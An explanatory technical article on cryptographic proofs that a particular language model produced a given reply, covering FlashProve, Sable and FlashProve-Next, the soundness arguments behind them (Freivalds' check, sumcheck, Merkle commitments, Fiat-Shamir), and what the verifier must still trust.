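# Inference proofs with an untrusted prover: what the verifier can rely on, and what secrecy requires

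## What is an inference proof, and who distrusts whom?

An inference proof is a cryptographic certificate that a particular language model produced a given reply to a given prompt. Inference means running a trained model. The company that runs the model makes the certificate, and anyone who receives it can check it on an ordinary computer, without having a copy of the model or assuming that the company's software or hardware worked correctly. Cryptographers had proofs of this kind for small image-recognition networks by 2021. Three systems for large language models appeared in November 2026 alone: FlashProve, from the AI company Anthropic and academic partners; Sable, from MoonMath.ai; and FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Liang Song.

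### Customers, evaluators and providers

Most people who use a large language model send a prompt to someone else's server and get text back. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) lists what they can't tell from that text: which model wrote it, whether the answer stopped early, whether the provider compressed the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that fix its behaviour) more than it advertised, and whether it made the random choices in ordinary text generation honestly. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives a longer list of ways a provider could secretly save money, including skipping layers, shortening the context, reducing the budget for hidden reasoning, and reusing a cached answer to an earlier, similar request. A provider who does these things rarely enough leaves no trace in the visible text.

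Clients cannot check a large model's output by running the model again themselves, as *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) points out. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) attribute the growth of third-party hosting to the difficulty of running such models.

The culprit may be someone other than the company that developed the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that secretly pass a request to a cheaper model, and attackers who alter the text on its way out. In another case, the developer itself disclosed the change. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Anthropic's model Claude Fable, dated June 9, 2026, warned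 of a classifier that would look for use in "frontier LLM development", which the terms of service forbade. Where the classifier detected such use, the model's behaviour would silently get worse. A customer who had read the card knew the policy but could not tell whether it had affected a particular reply. A switch to other weights would make the check of an inference proof fail, but an added hidden instruction would do so only if the proof covers hidden instructions.

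An outside evaluator, such as a safety institute, can test a model over the internet and publish its findings, but it cannot confirm that the company then serves the same model to customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes this problem alongside the customer's. With inference proofs, the evaluator can check its test replies against the same public fingerprint of the model that customers later use to check theirs, so that the findings apply to the model customers get. Anthropic also has in mind regulators who might require companies to serve only approved models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

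Developers also want to know that no insider has tampered with a deployed model, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page of the research organisation FAR.AI. The page cites an earlier public commitment by Anthropic to build a prototype that would in effect sign a model's outputs, so that others could attribute them to a specific set of weights. Providers distrust customers too, because a commercial model's weights are valuable and a certificate that revealed them would be useless to the company that has to issue it.

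### From commitment to check

The *provider* is the company, or its server, that runs the model and answers requests. The *prover* is the program, run by the provider, that makes the proofs. The *verifier* is the program that accepts or rejects proofs. The term also refers to whoever runs that program, who may be a customer, an evaluator or the provider's own security team.

Before any request arrives, the provider publishes a *weight commitment*, a short value that fixes the model's weights. It is made with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same string. The provider arranges the hashes in a *Merkle tree*, which lets a verifier check one part of the data without having the rest, as a single hash of the whole model would not. To build the tree, the provider cuts the data into blocks, hashes each block, then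 hashes the hashes in pairs, level by level, until only one remains, the root. To show that a block belongs to the tree, the prover supplies the block and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. For a tree of a million blocks, that takes twenty hashes. All three systems build such trees over a copy of the weights encoded with a Reed–Solomon code. The encoding turns even a small change in the weights into a difference in a large share of the blocks, so that random spot checks will find it.

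Anyone who holds a candidate set of weights can recompute a plain Merkle root and check whether it matches the published one. Solberg counts this as an advantage for models whose weights are public. But a provider with secret weights wants a *hiding* commitment, which mixes in random values so that the published string reveals nothing about the weights.

When a customer sends a prompt, the provider answers it first, and the prover makes the proof afterwards in a separate process. This keeps the service fast, but Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) notes that a doctored reply can reach its reader before the check exposes it.

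The customer now holds the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof. The verifier checks them without access to the weights, and accepts or rejects after some seconds of work on an ordinary processor. Help Net Security reports that with FlashProve, the customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and about 19 MB more for each proof, while the weights that the commitment fixes take up about 200 GB.

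### What the prover has to show

The *statement* is the exact public claim that a proof supports. It contains the weight commitment, the prompt, the reply and the decoding rule. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a score. The decoding rule uses these scores to choose the next token. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score, while sampling picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. Solberg writes the claim as $y = F(W, x, r)$, where $y$ is the reply, $W$ the committed weights, $x$ the prompt, $r$ a random seed that the provider did not choose, and $F$ the rule for running the model.

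The *witness* is the private data that make the statement true. It consists of the weights and every intermediate value between prompt and reply, and is so large that Sable's prover has to commit to about $6 \times 10^{11}$ numbers for one 16,384-token sequence through a 32-billion-parameter model.

What connects the witness to the statement is the *constraint system*, a set of equations that stand for the model's computation. Suppose that one step of a model multiplies two inputs by two weights, adds the products, divides by 16 and rounds down. The corresponding constraints could be

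$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad z = 16q + s, \qquad s \in \{0, 1, \dots, 15\}.$$

For given weights and inputs, exactly one set of whole numbers $z$, $q$ and $s$ satisfies the constraints, so a prover that claims a different result $q$ breaks at least one of them. Some functions, such as the exponential that models use to weigh earlier words against each other, have no convenient equation. For these, the system keeps a table of permitted input–output pairs and requires each such pair in the witness to appear in the table.

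The equations use arithmetic in a *finite field*, which here means whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime $p$, as hours do on a clock. Cryptographic checks need a finite field because a random test of the combined equations then detects a false one with overwhelming probability. Because the numbers wrap, the designer must also bound every quantity, so that an equation that holds in the field also holds for ordinary integers. In Sable, $p$ is about $2^{31}$ and a single sum inside the model can reach $2^{29}$, so the margin is thin.

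Such a proof system has three properties. *Soundness* means that no feasible prover, whatever its code, can get a false statement accepted except with tiny probability. Solberg puts the chance that a false claim gets through at any one round of Sable's underlying protocol at $2^{-103}$, if the hash function behaves like a random one. *Completeness* means that an honest, working prover can get a true statement accepted. Song's target for FlashProve-Next is at most about one failure in a million replies. *Zero knowledge* means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, provided the prover follows the protocol.

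Soundness needs no such proviso. The verifier is protected even if the provider runs a prover that is full of mistakes or written to cheat. But if the prover omits the random values that mask the weights, it may produce proofs that leak information about the weights and that every verifier still accepts.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the verifier's acceptance to be reliable. It includes the verifier's own program, but not the prover or the provider's graphics processors and their drivers.

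### Why the proof concerns an integer version of the model

The equations above use whole numbers, but language models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of leading digits and round off the rest. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, whereas adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Graphics processors usually carry more digits while they add, which reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. The order of addition varies with the kernel (the low-level routine that does the arithmetic) and with the batch of requests the server processes together. The same model can therefore compute slightly different token scores for the same prompt. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

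A proof of an exact result requires the computation to have a single correct output. FlashProve and Sable therefore use an *integer version of the model*, a fixed function on whole numbers that the designers derive from the floating-point original. Sable's version specifies every rounding step and replaces the non-linear functions with tables. The statement being proved concerns only the integer version.

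An integer version of a model only approximates the original. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of test text, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same token first as the original does at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, Solberg quotes disagreement at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. At 6.8% per token, and assuming positions are independent, a 100-token reply would agree throughout less than once in a thousand times. Consistent with this, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. Such mismatches are not evidence of fraud, but they mean that a provider who wants exact proofs has to serve the integer version.

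Song instead leaves the floating-point service unchanged. The server records intermediate values while it runs, and the prover later shows, for a random sample of operations, that each recorded output lies within the rounding error allowed for that operation on its recorded inputs. Each check starts from recorded inputs, so small errors do not accumulate across layers, but the statement being proved must include tolerances.

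### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists sought evidence that a program's individual answers were correct, without having to trust the program, long before anyone sold access to language models. In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checking, in which a checker runs beside an unverified program and decides whether its output is right for the given input. Kurt Mehlhorn and others later developed certifying algorithms, which return each answer with data that make it easy to check. For example, such an algorithm can test whether the nodes of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no link joins nodes of the same colour. It returns either a valid colouring or a closed loop with an odd number of links, which proves that no such colouring exists. George Necula's proof-carrying code, from the late 1990s, applies to software from untrusted suppliers. The supplier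 attaches a formal proof that the program obeys a safety rule, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. This proof covers every run of the program, whereas an inference proof covers only one.

The mathematics comes from interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985 together with zero knowledge. A weak verifier asks a powerful prover unpredictable questions, and a false claim is very unlikely to pass the verifier's checks. In 2008, Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum adapted this in *Delegating Computation* to a client who hands work to a server. Their protocol treats a computation as layers of simple operations. It reduces a claim about the last layer to a claim about the layer before, and so on back to the input, which the client can check alone, with far less effort than the whole computation would take.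 Neural networks are also built in layers, and Shahabi, in *GKR for LLM Inference Proving*, considers the protocol tailor-made for them. Sable's prover passes its claims backward through the model this way. The *Fiat-Shamir transform*, from 1986, turns the dialogue into a file that a provider can attach to a reply, by replacing the verifier's random questions with hashes of the prover's earlier messages.

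### FlashProve, Sable and FlashProve-Next

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team wrote FlashProve with co-authors at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released it as a research prototype on November 2, 2026. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture. It proves results of an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model, for contexts of up to 1,024 tokens. By default, a proof covers one token, the model's top choice after the given text. An optional policy covers every token of a stored reply under a looser criterion.

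Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai developed Sable. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random sampling and where the text stops, for models of about 30 billion parameters and sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. The proof is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg intends it for auditors and for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve-Next uses Anthropic's name but is Liang Song's own project. Its commitment covers the weights, hidden prompts, number formats and sampling rule, so its statement covers more of what a commercial service does. The statement is also looser, because an accepted proof only limits the share of bad computation and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule to below public thresholds. At the default setting, either share can be just under half.

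## Why does a fault in the prover lead to a rejected proof?

Provers are large programs that change often. Sable's prover, for example, is a Python program that generates and compiles much of its graphics-processor code while it runs. Ruling out errors in its results would also require examining the compiler, the driver and the chip. FlashProve's team proved the soundness of its protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but according to Help Net Security it used no formal tools on the prover. The verifier can still rely on an accepted proof, because soundness is a theorem about all possible provers.

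### One theorem for every prover

The definition of soundness covers any procedure that exchanges messages with the verifier within a limited computing budget, however that procedure works. This includes a program with a rounding bug, a correct program on a damaged chip, a program that an intruder has altered, and a program that the provider wrote in order to cheat. It also includes a chip that fails at random. Such a chip in effect picks one of many fixed behaviours, and if each of these gets a false statement accepted with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so does a random choice among them.

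The bound on the chance of accepting a false claim comes from the verifier's random questions and its checks of the answers, so nobody has to audit the prover for correctness before relying on an accepted proof. Testing the prover could not give this assurance, since tests cover only the faults that the testers provoke. A provider still has other reasons to audit the prover, such as secrecy and reliable service.

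### Freivalds' check

A check for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's arithmetic, shows the mechanism on a small scale. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published it in 1977. Suppose that the prover has to multiply

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},$$

and that a fault puts 51 in place of 50 in its answer $C$:

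$$AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

Freivalds' check lets the verifier test whether $AB = C$ without computing $AB$. The verifier draws a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. For $n \times n$ matrices, this takes $3n^2$ multiplications of single numbers, while redoing the matrix multiplication by the usual method takes $n^3$. For $n = 5{,}120$, the width of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that Sable proves, the check takes 79 million multiplications instead of 134 billion.

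Let the arithmetic wrap round at 101, and let the verifier draw each entry of $r = (r_1, r_2)$ from the numbers 0 to 100. Then

$$A(Br)=\begin{pmatrix}19r_1+22r_2\\43r_1+50r_2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Cr=\begin{pmatrix}19r_1+22r_2\\43r_1+51r_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two results differ by $r_2$ in the lower entry. The verifier misses the fault only if $r_2 = 0$, which has a 1 in 101 chance of happening. For instance, with $r = (3, 7)$, $Br$ is $(57, 77)$ and $A(Br)$ is $(211, 479)$, or $(9, 75)$ modulo 101. The faulty matrix gives $(211, 486)$, or $(9, 82)$, so the verifier rejects the proof.

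Any other wrong product is no more likely to pass the check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives an argument for random vectors of zeros and ones that also works for vectors modulo 101. Suppose the difference $AB - C$ has a nonzero entry in column $k$. Once every coordinate of $r$ except the $k$-th is fixed, one entry of $(AB - C)r$ is a constant plus a nonzero multiple of $r_k$, so at most one value of $r_k$ makes it zero. The fault therefore passes the check with probability at most 1/2 for vectors of zeros and ones, and at most 1/101 for vectors modulo 101. These bounds hold regardless of the error's size or cause. The verifier can lower them by repeating the check with fresh random vectors or by using a larger field.

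The check works because every entry of the answer affects the result. In *Maverick*, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) consider a version that takes less computation, for a weak client that sends a language model's matrix products to an untrusted server. In this version, only $t$ of the $m$ entries in the random vector are nonzero. If exactly one of the $m$ outputs is wrong, the check misses the error with a probability of at least $1 - t/m$, which is 98% for 100 nonzero entries out of 5,120. They repair the check by applying an error-correcting code to both sides, which spreads one wrong output over many positions.

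### Why the answer must come before the challenge

The bound of 1 in 101 holds only if the prover has settled on $C$ before anyone draws $r$. A prover that knows in advance that $r$ will be $(3, 7)$ can report $(50, 47)$ as the lower row of the product. Both numbers are wrong, but $3 \times 50 + 7 \times 47 = 479$, the same as for the correct row. For this $r$, 10,200 wrong matrices pass the check. An accidental fault is unlikely to produce one of them, but a dishonest prover can find one by solving a linear equation.

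Proof systems for inference therefore make the prover commit to its values before it sees the challenge. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, build a protocol around this order. They divide the model's computation into chunks, and the prover commits to all the values passed between chunks before it learns which chunks it will have to prove.

### Sumcheck

The verifier needs both matrices to carry out Freivalds' check. In a language model, one of them contains weights, which may be secret and are too large to send to every customer. Lim and Yong point out that a commitment does not solve this by itself, because an auditor cannot multiply a vector by weights that it knows only through a commitment. The *sumcheck protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, avoids the problem by reducing a claim about a very long sum to a claim about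 a single value.

Let $g$ be a polynomial in $n$ variables, with degree at most $d$ in each. The prover claims that the values of $g$ add up to $c$ over all $2^n$ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1.

1. The prover sends a polynomial $s_1(X)$ in one variable. It should equal the sum of $g(X, x_2, \dots, x_n)$ over all settings of $x_2, \dots, x_n$ to 0 or 1.
2. The verifier checks that $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = c$. It then draws a random field element $r_1$ and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that the terms $g(r_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$ add up to $s_1(r_1)$, a sum half as long.
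3. They do the same for each remaining variable. After $n$ rounds, the only claim left is that $g(r_1, \dots, r_n)$ has a certain value.

If $c$ is wrong, the correct polynomial fails the addition check in step 2, so the prover has to send a different one to pass. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so the chance that the verifier's random $r_1$ is one of those points is at most $d/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of elements in the field. If it isn't, the prover's claim in the next round is also false. Over all $n$ rounds, the prover's chance of ending with a true claim is at most $nd/|\mathbb{F}|$.

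The matrices from before need only one round. Number their rows and columns 0 and 1, and let $\tilde A(x, k)$ be the polynomial, linear in each variable, that equals the entry of $A$ in row $x$ and column $k$ whenever both are 0 or 1. Define $\tilde B(k, y)$ in the same way. The verifier draws $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, which are not row or column numbers at all but mix the rows and columns together. This gives $\tilde A(2, k) = 5 + k$ and $\tilde B(k, 3) = 8 + 2k$, and the true product has the value

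$$\sum_{k\in\{0,1\}}(5+k)(8+2k)=40+60=100.$$

The polynomial for the faulty matrix $C$ has the value 106, because the extra 1 in the corner is multiplied by $xy = 6$. The prover must now send a polynomial whose values at $k = 0$ and $k = 1$ add up to 106. The correct polynomial, $40 + 18k + 2k^2$, gives 100, so the prover sends, for example, $40 + 24k + 2k^2$, which gives $40 + 66 = 106$. The verifier then draws $k = 10$. The prover's polynomial gives 480, but $\tilde A(2, 10) \times \tilde B(10, 3)$ is $15 \times 28 = 420$. Modulo 101 these are 76 and 16, so the verifier rejects the proof.

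For this last comparison, the verifier needed only one value of $\tilde A$ and one of $\tilde B$, and the same would be true if the matrices had thousands of rows. In a language model, the verifier checks the value for the weights against the weight commitment. The value for the layer's input becomes a new claim about the previous layer's output.

A larger field gives a smaller bound on the error. A sum over $n = 20$ variables has about a million terms, and with $d = 3$ the error is at most $60/|\mathbb{F}|$. In the field of 101 elements, this bound is $60/101$, which is too weak to be useful. Sable's data are in a field of about $2^{31}$ elements, where the bound would be about $2^{-25}$, or 1 in 36 million. That is still too weak against a prover that can try repeatedly. Sable therefore draws its sumcheck challenges from a larger field of about $2^{124}$ elements, each made up of four elements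 of the smaller field, which reduces the bound to about $2^{-118}$.

A model also contains rounding steps and functions that the constraint system handles with tables. For the equations that must hold at every step, the verifier multiplies each by a random weight and runs a sumcheck to show that the total is zero. For table lookups, Sable uses a method called LogUp. Suppose that the prover looks up the values $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and claims that each table entry $v$ occurs $m(v)$ times among them. It then has to show that

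$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{Z-a_i}=\sum_{v}\frac{m(v)}{Z-v}$$

at a random point $Z$, which the verifier draws after the prover has committed to the values and the counts. If some $a_i$ is missing from the table, the left side has a term that grows without limit near $Z = a_i$ and the right side does not. The two sides are then different functions, and a random $Z$ will almost certainly show it. (The argument needs $N$ to be smaller than the prime at which the field wraps round, so Sable splits its lookups into batches.) Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, also build on sumcheck and lookups. Their system proves all the generated tokens of a reply from the small models GPT-2 and Gemma 3, and the verifier needs between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

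### How commitments tie the prover to one set of values

All these checks end in claims about single values of the witness and the weights. A prover that could choose those values after seeing the challenges would pass all the checks. Sable's prover therefore runs the model once, commits to the witness layer by layer, and sends the top hashes of its Merkle trees before it receives any challenge. To change a committed value later, it would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

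Near the end, the verifier uses random coefficients to combine the remaining claims into one claim about the committed data, then checks that claim at 153 random positions in the data's Reed–Solomon encoding. If the data do not fit the claim, each check has at least a 28% chance of detecting the mismatch, so the chance that all 153 miss it is at most about $0.717^{153}$, or $2^{-73}$.

Without such an encoding, spot checks are much weaker. In Lim and Yong's largest experiment, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the prover committed to the boundaries of 163 chunks and proved five of the chunks: the first, the last, and three that the protocol chose at random from the other 161. An audit like this would catch a fault in one particular interior chunk with probability 3/161, less than 2%, and it would take 37 independent audits to reach an even chance of catching it. Proving each selected chunk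 more rigorously would not improve these odds, because the guarantee against a faulty prover covers only the chunks that are checked.

### How hashes replace the verifier's questions

In the protocol so far, the verifier has to be online to send its challenges. The Fiat-Shamir transform removes this need. The prover hashes the statement together with its first message to get the first challenge. It then computes its next message, hashes everything up to that point to get the next challenge, and repeats these steps for the rest of the proof. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens contains about half a million such challenges. The verifier recomputes each hash from the finished file and checks every answer against the corresponding challenge.

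The hash ensures that the prover fixes its values before it learns the challenge. In the matrix example, the prover would take $r$ from a hash of $A$, $B$ and $C$. If it then adjusted $C$ to suit $r$, the hash would change and so would $r$. Sable hashes the decoding rule, the weight commitment, the prompt and the reply first, so each challenge depends on the exact statement being proved.

But the prover can now make attempts in private. If a false statement gets through with probability $\varepsilon$ per attempt, a prover that tries $Q$ times succeeds with probability up to about $Q\varepsilon$. In the toy check, where $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 101, a laptop would succeed almost at once. Lim and Yong measured this attack on their own protocol with GPT-2. The prover invents an intermediate value, looks at which chunks the hash selects, and starts over if they include a false one. Each attempt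 took 12.5 milliseconds. They conclude that the challenge has to come from outside, for example from a public source of random numbers, after the prover has registered its commitments. Sable's protocol has no outside source and depends on $\varepsilon$ being so small that $Q\varepsilon$ stays negligible for any feasible $Q$.

### Sable's error bound

Solberg's figure of $2^{-103}$ is the largest of several terms, each of which bounds the chance that one challenge lets a false claim escape.

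| Where a false claim could escape | Chance per attempt | Chance counting proof of work |
|---|---|---|
| One sumcheck round | $2^{-119.7}$ | $2^{-119.7}$ |
| Random weighting of the equations | $2^{-118.3}$ | $2^{-118.3}$ |
| Table lookups | $2^{-92.9}$ | $2^{-103.9}$ |
| Spot checks of the committed data | $2^{-73.4}$ | $2^{-103.4}$ |

*Proof of work* deliberately slows down retrying. Before the prover learns which positions the verifier will spot-check, it must solve a puzzle that takes about a billion ($2^{30}$) hash computations. An honest prover does this once per proof, but a cheating prover must do it for every attempt. The right-hand column therefore measures how much computation an attack needs. A prover with an accidental fault doesn't search for a lucky challenge, so the middle column applies to it, and the largest entry there is about one in $10^{22}$.

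For a prover that does search, Solberg's theorem bounds the chance of success by $Q \times 2^{-103.4}$ plus a much smaller term for collisions, where $Q$ is the number of hashes computed. A prover that computed a trillion hashes a second for a year would have a $Q$ of about $2^{65}$ and about a one in 400 billion chance of success.

The theorem assumes that the outputs of the hash function BLAKE3 can be treated as truly random and that collisions are infeasible to find. It also assumes that the committed weights are whole numbers between −127 and 127. The proof does not check this, but for a public model anyone can confirm it by recomputing the commitment. Solberg acknowledges that one step in the analysis of the spot checks combines known results in a way that no published theorem exactly covers. The term from this step is about $2^{-164}$, so it could be off by a factor of a trillion without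 affecting the total, but a mistake in the reasoning itself would be more serious.

### Four faults in Sable

Suppose a sum inside the model comes to 1,000, and the integer version of the model requires the prover to divide it by 16 and round to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. The correct result is 63. If $q$ is the result the prover commits to, the constraint requires $1000 + 8 - 16q$ to lie between 0 and 15, and for $q = 63$ it is 0. If a stray particle flips a bit in the graphics processor's memory and the prover commits to 59 instead, the expression equals 64, which is not in the table of permitted values, so the lookup check fails. Solberg proves that each such group of constraints accepts exactly one output, so any other wrong number would also have failed.

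Sable's prover computes each layer's values three times, once to commit to them, once to prove the constraints and once to answer the spot checks, because it has no room to store them. If a bit flip affects only a later pass, the commitment is correct but the prover's messages no longer agree with it, so a sumcheck or a Merkle path check fails. If the flip hits a stored weight, the prover makes a claim that contradicts the committed weights. A flip does no harm if the program never reads the affected memory again, because the statement is still true and the proof is still valid.

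A wrong kernel makes the same kind of error systematically. One that always rounds down would turn 1,000 into 62. The expression would then come to 16, just outside the permitted range, and the lookup check would fail again. The faulty kernel might instead be in the software that served the reply, while the prover works correctly. If the error changed a token, the prover finds that no valid witness exists for the reply. If the error changed no tokens, the reply is still what the integer version of the model would have given, and the prover can prove it.

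A faster kernel causes no trouble if it produces the same integers. Solberg's prover records the graphics processor's work for one middle layer and replays it for the others, which cut the time for a 4,096-token proof from 133 to 106 seconds. The proofs were byte-for-byte identical, and the verifier needed no change.

If the provider swaps the model, the prover can build its Merkle trees over the other model's weights. The top hashes then don't match the published weight commitment, and the verifier rejects the proof before running any sumcheck. Alternatively, the prover can copy the correct top hashes from any earlier proof but compute with the other weights. The sumchecks then lead to claims about the weights that are false for the committed ones, so the final test of the committed data fails. A separate hash in the statement fixes the tables and scaling constants, so the provider can't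 change those either. This assumes that the published commitment belongs to the advertised model.

Suppose the provider uses greedy decoding, and someone replaces the highest-scoring next token, which has a score of 5,120, with one that has a score of 4,864. Sable's constraints subtract the score of each of the 152,064 entries in the model's vocabulary from the chosen token's score, and require every difference to lie between 0 and about 16.8 million. The difference from the highest-scoring token is −256, which wraps around in the field's arithmetic to a number above 2.1 billion, so the range check fails. If the provider samples its tokens instead, the verifier checks that each token is the one the random seed selects.

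An attacker may also alter the token on its way to the customer, after the prover has finished. The customer's verifier then hashes the altered reply and gets different challenges from the start, so the prover's answers don't fit them.

Solberg tested the verifier on small two-layer models by corrupting each message of a proof in turn, making a proof with different weights, and trying tokens that did not follow from the seed. The verifier rejected all of these. Such tests cannot establish soundness, because they try only a few of the possible provers, but they can reveal a missing check in the verifier.

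### What soundness does not promise

A rejection does not show that the reply was wrong. If a bit flips while the prover is writing the proof of a correct reply, the verifier rejects the proof and cannot tell this accident from fraud. The provider can run the prover again, and if the hardware fault was temporary, the new proof should be valid. Repeated honest attempts will never produce a valid proof of a false statement.

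Sable's guarantee is also limited to provers with realistic computing power. A commitment made of hashes depends on this limit, because a prover able to find collisions could open the same commitment to two different values. Freivalds' check with a secret random vector works without the limit, because even a prover with unlimited computing power can't guess the vector. Merbaum and colleagues keep this property in their version.

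The verifier learns only that the statement, as the constraint system encodes it, holds for the committed weights. Lim and Yong distinguish whether anyone can prove something false about the equations from whether the equations describe the intended model. Soundness concerns only the first question, so a faulty commitment step or a missing constraint can lead to a valid proof of something other than what the customer wanted to know.

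Soundness also doesn't guarantee that a proof will arrive. A broken prover may crash or produce only rejected proofs. Even a correct Sable prover aborts if a value inside the model leaves its permitted range. Solberg found no such cases in 3.45 million tokens of standard test text or in 160 sequences designed to provoke them, but someone who knows the weights could search more systematically.

A provider can also withhold proofs on purpose. When the random seed depends on a number the customer supplies, the provider could refuse requests until it gets a seed it likes. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals for each prompt, and Lim and Yong would have the service record missed deadlines and let its operator decide the penalty. Bad proofs also take up the verifier's time. Sable's verifier runs its quickest checks first, but a proof that fails only at the last spot check takes as long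 to reject as a good one takes to accept, about 19 seconds on one processor core for 4,096 tokens.

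## What must the verifier still trust?

Soundness protects a customer only if they check the proof against the right statement with a correct program. They lose that protection if they received the wrong weight commitment or their program leaves out a check. Solberg lists three "trust anchors" that Sable's verifier relies on. The first is a registry that publishes the weight commitment together with a digest (a short hash) of every constant and table outside the weights. The second is the verifier's own conversion of text into tokens, and the third is a nonce, a random number that the verifier picks. The verifier must also trust its own program and the machine that runs it, the hash function, and the specification that defines what the program should check.

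### The weight commitment and the digest

Sable's digest fixes the weights, the tables, the model's dimensions, and the scaling exponents, shifts and biases in every layer, because what the model does depends on all of them.

The exponential table controls how much the model attends to each earlier token. It gives 1,024 for the best-matching token and falls gradually to 0 for worse matches. If the provider could choose the digest, it could substitute a table that gives 1,024 for the best match and 0 for everything else, so each part of the attention mechanism would read only one earlier token. The replies would get much worse, but the proofs would still pass, because the weights would match the commitment and the table would match the digest.

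If a provider could choose the commitment, its server could run a cheaper model and send that model's commitment with the reply and a valid proof. Solberg therefore requires that neither value ever come from the server. Ticong reports the same requirement for FlashProve, whose customers must get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity.

The rule is about where the customer gets the values, not who computes them. When the weights are secret, the provider usually has to compute the commitment itself. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a design for auditing randomly chosen replies, has the provider start the service by publishing a hash of the model it claims to serve. If everyone uses that hash, the provider can't give auditors one commitment and ordinary customers another. But a provider that committed to a cheaper model at the start would pass every audit against that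 commitment.

### The prompt, the decoding rule and the nonce

A Sable statement contains token numbers, not text. If the provider converted the prompt into tokens, it could drop a paragraph or insert an instruction, and the prover could make a valid proof for the altered sequence. Solberg therefore has the client convert the prompt with its own copy of the tokenizer, the program that maps text to tokens. The client also has to turn the reply's tokens back into text itself. It must receive the whole sequence, including any system prompt the server adds at the start. A provider that keeps its system prompt secret needs a different arrangement. Tokens the server inserts later, such as search results, belong in the statement only if the client can check where they came from.

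The customer should also fix the decoding rule in the request and compare it with the rule in the statement being proved. In Sable, the rule includes a maximum length, and the proof shows that the reply ended either at a stop token or at that maximum. A provider that could choose the maximum could set it to 200 tokens, cut off every longer answer there, and still prove that it had followed the rule.

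The nonce affects the reply when the model samples its tokens, but not under greedy decoding. Sable hashes the nonce with the weight commitment, the prompt and the decoding rule to get the random seed, which determines every random choice in the reply. If the provider picked the nonce, it could try many nonces and keep the reply it preferred. It would need about a thousand attempts to get a reply that the model gives once in a thousand runs. FlashProve-Next uses one nonce from the client, which prevents the provider from reusing an old reply, and another from the server. Song explicitly leaves a provider that tries many server nonces outside the guarantee.

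### The verifier's program and machine

A verifier program from the provider could be written to accept any proof, and the provider's website could show a "verified" badge without checking anything. The customer needs source code that independent people have examined, and has to compile it or get a compiled copy from someone trustworthy. A bug in the code can also let a false proof through. The customer also has to trust the compiler, the operating system, the processor and any libraries the verifier uses. For example, the verifier in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, contains no GPU code but depends on an outside library for elliptic-curve arithmetic.

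The customer chooses the equipment that runs the verifier, whereas methods that rely on secure chips in the provider's servers require trust in the chips' manufacturer. Because a verifier's answer depends only on its input, the customer can also easily cross-check the equipment by repeating the check on a different processor, with a verifier built by a different compiler. Comparing two verifiers is less useful the more code they share. Sable has a slow verifier in Python, which takes 94 seconds for a 4,096-token proof, and a faster one with its core in C++. Both use the same Python code to organise the checks, so a mistake in that code would affect both.

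Some verifiers hand part of their work to others, which adds to what the client must trust. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the client's verifier checks the proof but sends some computationally heavy public calculations to an outside worker. For checks that the cryptographic proof does not cover, the client must assume that at least one of the prover and the worker computes correctly, and that nobody controls both.

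### The hash function and public parameters

Sable uses SHA-256 for the weight commitment and the digest, and BLAKE3 for the Merkle trees and the challenges. If the provider could design the hash function, it might build in a secret way to find collisions, and then open one commitment to two different models. A customer has no practical way to test for this weakness and relies on the failure of years of public attempts to break these functions. Sable's challenges come from BLAKE3's inner function, used in a sequential mode that Solberg devised to save computation. This mode is not part of the BLAKE3 standard, and Solberg justifies it with a general theorem about constructions of this type.

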